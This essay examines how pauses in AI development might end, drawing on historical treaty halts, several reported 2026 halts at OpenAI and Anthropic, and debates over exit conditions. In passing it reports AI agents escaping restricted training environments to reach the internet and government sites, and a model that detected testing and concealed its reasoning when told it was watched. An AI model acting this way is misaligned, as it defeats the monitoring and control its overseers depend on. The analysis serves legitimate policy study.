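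The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful comparison because it set numerical limits on technology that navies had not yet built. It capped most new battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches, and allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. Navies responded by building powerful cruisers just under the 10,000-ton limit for smaller ships. AI developers might well respond to a compute cap in the same way.

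Under Article XXIII, the Washington Naval Treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and then continue until two years after any member gave notice. Japan, which had come to resent its smaller share of warship tonnage, gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone on the first possible date. Finke mentions both a 14-year minimum and a 24-year period, but the second figure must be a slip.

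The two years gave the other navies plenty of warning. The United States, Britain and France signed a looser treaty in 1936, with a clause that let them exceed its limits if countries outside the treaty did. Japan had begun designing a new class of battleship before the old treaty expired, and in 1937 it started building the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the former limit. The three signatories raised their own limit to 45,000 tons in 1938.

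Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, while the limits were still in force, so the Second World War can't fairly be blamed on the treaty's end. Finke considers the treaty relatively successful. The government that wanted to leave had the smaller permitted fleet, which supports the earlier worry that a freeze in AI would appeal less to a follower than to a leader.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 ended when the stronger party, the United States, withdrew. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit defences against long-range missiles because each feared that a good defence would let the other strike first and survive. The treaty had no end date. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that it prevented Americans from defending themselves against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

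The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 had few immediate effects. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that had never entered into force. But the two countries had signed a new treaty reducing their warheads in May 2002, just before the withdrawal took effect. The United States installed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons meant to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them. The end of an arms treaty can take years to have its full effect because missiles take so long to develop, but AI companies that already had the chips could start a large training run within days.

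Other arms agreements ended when their terms ran out or when a successor replaced them. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It had a ten-year term, which the two governments could extend once by up to five years. In 2021, they extended it by the full five years.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, lost much of its force well before it expired in February 2026. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never restarted. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of violations, but said it would keep to the limits. The parties to an AI pause could likewise lose the monitoring first, while the limits remained formally in force until an expiry date that everyone knew.

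Governments have also cheated on treaties that are still in force. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the meeting, organised by individual scientists, with the treaty between states. The scientists had kept their moratorium without inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly continued a large biological weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have risked their career to publish slightly earlier, while Soviet generals expected a military advantage. An AI pause among cooperative researchers might resemble the scientists' moratorium, but a pause between the United States and China would probably be closer to the treaty.

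North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, took the notice back before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many other members still do not recognise its withdrawal, as Finke notes, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

### Halts that stayed

Members of the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, voted in 1982 to reduce commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. They promised to assess the effects by 1990 at the latest and to consider setting other limits. This promise was weaker than an exit condition because members could complete the review and keep the limits at zero.

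The commission's scientists then developed a method for calculating catches that whale populations could sustain. The members accepted it in 1994 but never agreed on the inspection and observation system to go with it. Many had also come to oppose all commercial whaling, however many whales there were. Changing the catch limits requires a three-quarters majority, so those members could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

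Some countries got around the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway was exempt under the commission's rules because it had formally objected, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan continued catching whales under an exemption for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify, but Japan returned to the Antarctic the next year under a new programme. In 2018 the commission's members rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial catches again, by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

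Japan's exit from the whaling moratorium was an unplanned end for one member, but it caused no surge in whaling. Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic and now hunts only in its own waters, partly because few Japanese people still eat much whale meat. Demand for more capable AI is far greater, so a country that left an AI pause would have much stronger reasons to expand AI development quickly.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month suspension of plans to extend the lives of the country's nuclear reactors and took the oldest ones offline. During those three months it reconsidered nuclear power and decided to phase it out, and the last reactors closed in 2023. That was a legitimate decision for an elected government to make, but some opponents of an AI pause fear that a pause would also become permanent.

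### How much can these cases show?

There are too few cases to estimate probabilities reliably. The research halts of 1974 and 2014 both ended after their stated conditions were met. But even if only 22% of such halts ended that way, two chosen at random would both do so about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so these two successes are compatible with a fairly low success rate.

The best-known halts are not a random sample, because people remember the ones that ended dramatically or lasted for decades and forget the minor ones that quietly lapsed. Someone who fears a permanent AI pause can cite the whaling moratorium and Germany's nuclear phase-out, while someone who wants a pause can cite Asilomar. To test these views fairly, a researcher would list every halt and record how each was supposed to end before looking at what happened.

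These cases are mainly useful as evidence of what can go wrong. A government can miss its own deadline for writing new rules, as the United States did twice with gain-of-function research. A party can prepare to resume while the others assume the halt will continue, as the Soviet Union did before resuming nuclear tests in 1961. Members can agree on a scientific method for lifting a ban and still leave the ban in place, as those of the International Whaling Commission did. None of these failures is specific to its field, so negotiators of an AI pause would be wise to plan for all three.

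It is much harder to say how often these endings would occur with AI. Governments could detect most large nuclear tests from abroad and count battleships in their docks, but a training run looks like any other work in a data centre. Two years' notice was useful for battleships because they took years to build, but in an AI pause, two years could be longer than the whole time available to respond. Methods for building better AI may also keep improving during a halt, whereas the halt in whaling did not make whales much easier to catch.

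The biggest difference from Asilomar is that resuming work may not be a safe way to learn how dangerous superintelligence is. The biologists did not know how dangerous their experiments were, so they restarted cautiously, with weakened bacteria and several barriers, and discovered that the danger was small. That approach was reasonable because a single escaped bacterium would probably not have been a catastrophe. AI researchers could likewise restart with models slightly beyond the old limit. But if Scher and colleagues are right that the first serious failure of a superintelligence could be irreversible, researchers would need much better evidence before they began building one.

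## How have halts in AI development ended so far?

AI companies stopped parts of their own work several times in 2026, and the US government forced one of them to withdraw two models. The completed halts whose dates are public each lasted less than three weeks. The company that stopped usually chose the condition for resuming and judged whether the condition was met. Some companies had promised years earlier to stop in certain circumstances, and the largest change to those promises came just before the halts began.

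### Promises to stop if safeguards fell behind

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not keep risk acceptable through these safeguards. Under the commitment's exit condition, work could resume once the required safeguards were in place.

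OpenAI has a similar policy, called the Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework committed the company to pause if a model reached the danger level OpenAI calls "Critical". OpenAI has also pledged to slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

Anthropic described the safeguards for its lower safety levels in detail but left those for the higher levels mostly undefined, hoping to specify them later. As a result, its conditions for ending a pause were clearest for the models least likely to need a long one.

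### Why Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

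Anthropic also feared that no company could provide some of the safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, describes one security standard meant to stop the world's most capable hackers as "currently not possible". Under the old promise, a model that needed such protection might have halted Anthropic's work until governments helped, and Anthropic thought governments were moving slowly. It could have filled in the blank levels with requirements that were easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

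Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

The new promise concerns models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But it will also end the delay if, in its words, "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

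Only one of those two exit conditions concerns safety. The other is easier to meet than the condition for starting the delay, because Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead to start the delay but can end it once it no longer believes it has one. By contrast, Alaga and Schuett suggested a higher bar for resuming than for pausing.

A delay also uses up the lead it depends on. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, a follower needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, and half the gap closes in the first four months. If Anthropic thought half its original lead was no longer significant, it could resume after about four months, whatever its safety researchers had achieved. The policy leaves Anthropic to judge whether its lead is still significant.

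Anthropic also promised that if every competitor with a comparable model could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, it would delay its own work until it matched their precautions. Neither promise would require Anthropic to stop in a close race against careless rivals, although Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The critics have a point, because a promise to pause is most useful in a close race, which is when Anthropic withdrew it. Still, a company that kept a promise to pause with exit conditions it couldn't meet might well have abandoned the promise later, after training a dangerous model.

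### The halts of 2026

Most of the companies' halts came after AI agents exceeded the limits their developers had set, in some cases affecting other organisations.

| What stopped | Condition for resuming | Who judged | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff's use of a long-running model, before July | New safeguards work in tests | OpenAI | Limited access restored |
| Two Anthropic models, 12 June | Government consent | US government | Models returned on 1 July |
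| Some OpenAI training, in the summer | Stronger defences and wider monitoring | OpenAI | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | More evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Some Anthropic training, disclosed in September | Security exit criteria for reassigned teams | Anthropic | Described as temporary |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, from 20 September | A security gap fixed, and more testing | OpenAI | Resumed on 1 October |
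| Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on 30 November | Satisfactory progress by January | Anthropic | Not yet over |

The first halt in the table had an unusually concrete exit condition. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some employees a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that existing tests had not anticipated, so OpenAI suspended access. It wrote new tests based on those failures, retrained the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it.

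OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged that everything they missed was minor, so it restored limited access. A replay tests only for failures that somebody has already noticed, and OpenAI acknowledged that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

### Two weeks in the summer

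The next halt became public only after it was over. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often by running code and using other tools, and the training process rewards its successes. OpenAI had also found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking ability.

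During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened the environments in which it trains models, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. The new monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed for the activity being monitored. OpenAI restarted work in stages. Staff checked each kind of research separately and moved safety research to the new environments first. A significant amount of work on Astra had still not restarted on 18 August.

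OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold because it first wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller training runs and tests. Of the conditions the companies set in 2026, this one is the closest to the technical conditions proposed for a long pause. It is also one of the vaguest, because OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. When OpenAI later announced that training had resumed, it referred to "our frontier models" in general, so it is unclear whether this included the largest run.

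In a statement quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. OpenAI's halt is some evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for one company to halt alone. But a company loses far less of its lead in a two-week halt than it would in a halt of several months.

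### The wider halt in September

On 20 September another training run went beyond its limits, and OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the security gap behind the incident and test its own defences with further attacks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

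OpenAI also gave a looser condition, promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An inspector with access could check whether a particular gap was closed, but not whether OpenAI's managers were confident enough.

The incident suggests that the summer restart was a small-scale false pass. OpenAI had strengthened and tested its training environments before resuming, but by its own account its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption failed about a month after the August announcement.

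Stopping the run also took longer than planned. In August OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. In September the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, which it described as 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts with the single run on 20 September. Condon dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, so the wider halt apparently lasted about six days.

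OpenAI seems to have met its stated conditions. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found several previously unknown weaknesses that let them do so. OpenAI fixed these and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down. It then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest claim, and finding several new weaknesses is also a reason to expect that others remain.

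Outsiders had little chance to object because OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

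After the halt, OpenAI abandoned the model from the 20 September run. It now trains frontier models without any connection to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages instead. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, this restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". The halt ended on fairly clear conditions, but OpenAI did not explain what the safeguards would have to achieve for the restriction to end.

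During the same halt, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and was more likely to go ahead without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base. Most proposals for ending a pause concern when developers may continue, but sometimes the better response to a failed test is to discard the model and try again.

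thezvi suggested that Anthropic should reciprocate by holding back its next top models until the end of the year. He would have released it from this if OpenAI upgraded its best models or anyone plausibly caught up with Anthropic. Like Anthropic's own promise, his proposal would let the company resume when its lead disappeared, even if its models were no safer.

### Anthropic's halts and Amodei's objection to a full pause

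In mid-August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it became the second of the leading AI companies to reveal that it had temporarily paused some advanced training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic chose its own security exit criteria for the teams it had reassigned, so those teams had to meet a standard rather than wait for a set date.

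The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November lasts six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Finke's plan for a treaty also sets a fixed period that could be extended, but rival governments would have to agree on the extension, whereas Anthropic can decide alone.

Anthropic presents steps like these as an alternative to a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He also thinks developers can build AI safely, because the danger depends on how carefully they train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they are willing to hold them back. Since a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI, he wants a careful company to set an example that others feel pressure to follow. In recruitment,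 for instance, Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits that this strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field. He therefore proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development.

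The halts of 2026 are only weak evidence against his claim that a pause is infeasible. They show that two leading companies could each stop important work for a while without an international agreement, but his objection is mainly about other countries, and the halts did not require any Chinese company to act. Someone who wanted a longer pause could accept nearly all of his proposed laws and still disagree with him about whether slowing down is enough.

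### A halt the company did not choose

The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. The suspension applied only to deployment, so it did not test whether a government could stop training. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether the models, the safeguards or the government's opinion had changed.

The episode shows that a government can halt the use of a frontier model very quickly when it wants to, but that willingness may not last. In September, when OpenAI stopped training, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. An international pause would need at least two governments to stay willing for years.

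### From days to years

A short halt avoids most of the pressures that would weaken a long one. At the rate Gan assumes, compute grows by about 4% in 11 days and 64-fold in three years. Competitors gain little in two weeks, and investors and voters have little time to lose patience. The companies' halts were also partial, because customers could still use existing models and staff could continue other research.

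The conditions for ending OpenAI's halt were also easier to meet. OpenAI mostly had to repair known faults in its own systems, which engineers can do in days. Ending a long pause would probably require showing that models nobody has built yet will behave well. OpenAI faced a version of that problem with its largest run, but its public statements include no result that other developers could use as a standard.

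OpenAI was also able to end its pause without convincing rivals or Chinese officials that its defences were ready. It had strong commercial reasons to conclude that they were, and it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. Frequent short halts may be a sensible way to deal with faults small enough to repair afterwards, but they would be a poor way to deal with an irreversible failure.

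The public record is also incomplete, in a way that probably makes companies look more cautious than they are. Companies have more reason to announce a halt than to disclose that they noticed a similar danger and carried on, so outsiders cannot count the cases in which a company should have halted but didn't.

Outside assessors could help with this. Under September's White House accord, independent auditors are to check each company's internal controls and a board committee is to review the results, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers.

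thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September, which was the access an employee has. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Its task is to investigate and publish, so OpenAI would still make the decision to resume after another halt.

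## Is an unplanned end worse than a pause with fixed conditions?

Negotiators can set exit conditions for a pause, but even carefully written ones can't guarantee that it won't end in withdrawal or cheating. Conditions probably make a collapse less likely, because a government that knows how the pause can end has less reason to withdraw. But they also create a new risk that developers will pass a required test by cheating or by luck.

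### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What happens | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sound planned end | Researchers meet the conditions, and resuming really is acceptably safe | The benefits people missed while they waited |
| False pass | The parties lift the limits by mistake | Possibly a catastrophe that surprises everyone |
| Collapse | Members leave, cheat or stop enforcing the limits | Possibly a catastrophe during a race, plus the trust needed for another pause |
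| Never-ending pause | The limits stay in force long after they have stopped being useful | The benefits of more capable AI |

A false pass and a collapse could both lead to an AI system that nobody can control. After a false pass, inspectors would still be at work and the limits might be rising in steps, so someone could notice the mistake in time. After a collapse, developers would be racing each other. But people would know that a collapse was dangerous, whereas after a false pass they would trust the new systems and might give them important responsibilities.

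Recent testing suggests that false passes are a serious possibility. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could detect about half the time that safety testers were testing it. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. They told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

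### Barnett's case that a pause could become indefinite

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite ban at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions with no predictable end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could pass such a ban deliberately, keep extending a temporary one, or write rules so strict that development stopped without a formal ban. His example of the last was nuclear power in the United States, where new plants remained legal but capacity had hardly grown since 1990.

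Barnett expected governments to extend a pause by default. If developers had to prove that a model was safe, he doubted they could do so even in decades, because the model might hide its intentions. Compute overhang would make ending the pause harder each year, since a longer pause would mean a bigger jump in capabilities when it ended. Governments that feared this jump might keep delaying the restart, which would make the jump bigger.

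Barnett also thought that the drawbacks of a pause would grow over time and its benefits would shrink. Researchers would do the most useful safety work early on, and as training became cheaper, enforcers would have to watch more and more people. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive because each country gains by refusing to cooperate with the others, and he expected the gains from AI to be far larger. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

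Barnett agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but he did not think the evidence for a catastrophe was strong enough to justify a police state. His optimism rested partly on how well GPT-4 behaved. That evidence has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026.

Another participant in the debate replied that people would give up a pause before they accepted that much surveillance. If that is right, Barnett's argument is mostly a reason to expect pauses to collapse.

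### Bostrom's estimate of what waiting costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure disease and ageing. His analysis counts only the interests of people alive now.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

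(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure has attracted a lot of attention, but it is not a recommendation to launch at that level of risk. People could also wait a few years and launch when the risk was lower. Bostrom models this by assuming that the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and that safety research removes a fixed share, g, of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is then t* years from now:

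t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here r = −ln(1 − g) is the rate of safety progress, m₀ = 1/40 is today's yearly death rate, and m₁ = 1/1,400 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
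|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The longest waits come at moderate rates of progress. When progress is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and when it is very fast, researchers soon finish. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3.

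The answer depends heavily on age. Suppose the risk from launching the AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Someone with ten years left to live would do best with a launch in about four months, and someone with sixty years left would do best with a launch in nearly 13 years. A government that set exit conditions by majority vote would therefore favor some citizens' interests over others', even if everyone agreed about the danger.

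Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He would therefore move quickly to that point and pause there, usually for a few months to a few years. But developers would have to stop when they are most tempted to continue. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that a late pause would be harder to achieve than an immediate one, though he expects both to be hard.

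In his last model, Bostrom adds safety tests, and the result favours exit conditions over a fixed date. He assumes the tests are very weak. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time, so a test mainly screens out very dangerous systems. Even so, decision-makers do slightly better by launching early after repeated passes and waiting longer after failures than by picking a date in advance.

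### How much weight the estimate can bear

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so under Bostrom's model he would be less patient than the average person, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

The biggest limitation of Bostrom's model is that it ignores people not yet born. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other risks humanity would face while it waited. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. That is still far below the risks at which Bostrom's formula sometimes supports launching.

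Bostrom's model also assumes that medicine will not improve much without superintelligence. He acknowledges that it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch if people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years. A pause that let people keep using very capable AI for medical research could therefore do much less harm than his main figures imply, though he warns that clinical trials would delay the benefits.

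When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he asked readers not to fixate on the numbers. He does not think the paper supports any policy by itself. But the paper does show that a permanent pause would be a serious loss to people alive today, which some pause proposals hardly address.

Bostrom thinks that whether a pause risks becoming permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company that pauses alone can wait only until a competitor catches up, but a tightly enforced international ban has no such limit because no competitor is allowed to continue. A single body with broad discretion over when the pause ends might also keep finding reasons to delay.

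PauseAI's remedy is to state the exit conditions in advance. Bostrom agrees that a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts anyone could write sensible criteria precisely enough.

### Could the industry fail to restart?

A pause might also last too long because nobody could afford to restart AI development. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on rising investment and on Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper and faster chips. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and the mood of the market. wolajacy argues that investors would be hard to win back once they lost interest, and that a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period with little money for the field.

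wolajacy's evidence is how easily the market takes fright. In November 2026 investors panicked over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that share prices fell so far that President Trump stepped in to reinstate him. If a crisis at one company could do that, a government ban on the industry's next product might well do more.

However, investors would still have a reason to pay for data centres if existing models remained in use. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, a commentary on Plan A, argues that current AI could support years of innovation and economic growth if companies built more capacity to run it. The argument that the industry might fail to restart also conflicts with the fear of a compute overhang, because investors who abandoned the industry would stop buying the chips that are supposed to pile up during a pause.

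Even if AI development lost all momentum, progress would probably continue slowly. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose notes that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same budget would buy 64 times as much after 15 years. Gan assumes that a lab's compute grows that much in three years. So wolajacy's scenario could delay superintelligence by decades, but it is less convincing as an argument that nobody would ever build it.

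Clear exit conditions might help prevent an AI winter. Investors could use the remaining research problems to estimate when training might resume, whereas an open-ended pause would give them little basis for doing so.

### The view that some systems should never exist

Not everyone would count a permanent pause as a failure. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi discusses handoverism, the idea that people should let AI systems take charge and try to make sure that the right ones do. The only alternative he knows of that he thinks is less doomed is not building superintelligent AI. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* objects to the assumption that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, is inevitable, and presents not building it as an obvious solution, though not an easy one.

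People who believe that no test could show superintelligence to be acceptable have little reason to want exit conditions, because they would consider any passing result false.

Many supporters of a long pause hold the more moderate view that it keeps the choice open. People who decide they have waited too long can still build superintelligence, but they may never get another chance if they build it and lose control of it. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help guide the transition.

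Many people alive now would die before anyone made the choice, so it would not stay open for them. Barnett also feared that after centuries of enforced stagnation, people might come to see it as natural, or that some other disaster might strike first. These are good objections to a pause of centuries, but they are much weaker against one of ten or twenty years.

Carlsmith points out that opponents of restraint face a hard question too. If they admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down considerably, but still refuse to slow down, they have no plan for that case.

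### The case that collapse is the worst outcome

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. When each system is only slightly better than the one before, researchers can find its faults and use well-tested models to help fix them. After a sudden jump, the new system might be much more capable than its overseers and all their trusted AI combined. A pause that ended in a rush would therefore create the conditions she fears most.

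She doubts that gradual relaxation would fully solve the problem. Even if governments released the accumulated hardware in stages, the computing power legally available for training would grow faster than without a pause. She also expects the countries in a pause to quarrel over when to lift it, perhaps violently, so she thinks they are unlikely to keep to a carefully planned schedule.

She also worries that a pause would hold back the more careful developers, who would have to catch up with the less careful ones when it failed. If only some countries paused, the researchers who cared least about safety would be the most likely to join labs elsewhere, and could do so without leaving home. Illegal labs in the pausing countries could rent hardware abroad. PauseAI replies that governments could track chip sales and that private groups would probably need at least another decade to do secretly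 what the largest companies could do openly.

A failed pause could also make the next one harder to achieve. Bostrom warns that if people paused too early and decided it had been pointless, they might refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Governments might also accuse each other of cheating, and some of those accusations could be correct.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) gives a more recent version of the case. Its author supported a pause but became more wary after a long conversation with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs. antra doubts that governments could restrict the training of new AI for more than three or four years before somebody defected. A country can use secret AI every day without telling anyone, whereas it usually has to reveal a secret nuclear weapon to get any benefit from it.

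antra also thinks that politics would make lifting a pause almost impossible. Anyone who foresaw this would have no reason to wait for permission and would start cheating early. On this view, a pause that threatens to last forever is likely to collapse, so the two failures have the same cause.

The author replied that a pause could work if people settled the incentives before a crisis, and that political operators would do more damage without a plan. This is one of the better arguments for fixed conditions. But antra expects politicians to discard any prepared plan at the critical moment, and nobody has tested who is right.

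The advantage for countries that do not pause may be smaller than Belrose feared. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. If American companies kept new models private for another six months, Chinese developers would learn from them about six months later. The article concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

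This is reassuring about a modest American slowdown that fails, but less so about a full pause lasting several years, which would give a country that kept working time to pass the leader. It also does not apply to a country that secretly cheated with methods its rivals had not discovered.

### What a failed pause could leave behind

If researchers spent two years improving their tests and safeguards before a pause collapsed, developers could still use those improvements in a race. On Gan's assumed figures, a year of research would more than halve a lab's risk of catastrophe, even if that research later lost half its value.

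Belrose doubted that researchers could learn much during a pause. She pointed out that before 2020 alignment researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on, and she thought much of the theory they produced had aged badly. Her objection was stronger when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4 than it is today, when they would have much more capable models to study.

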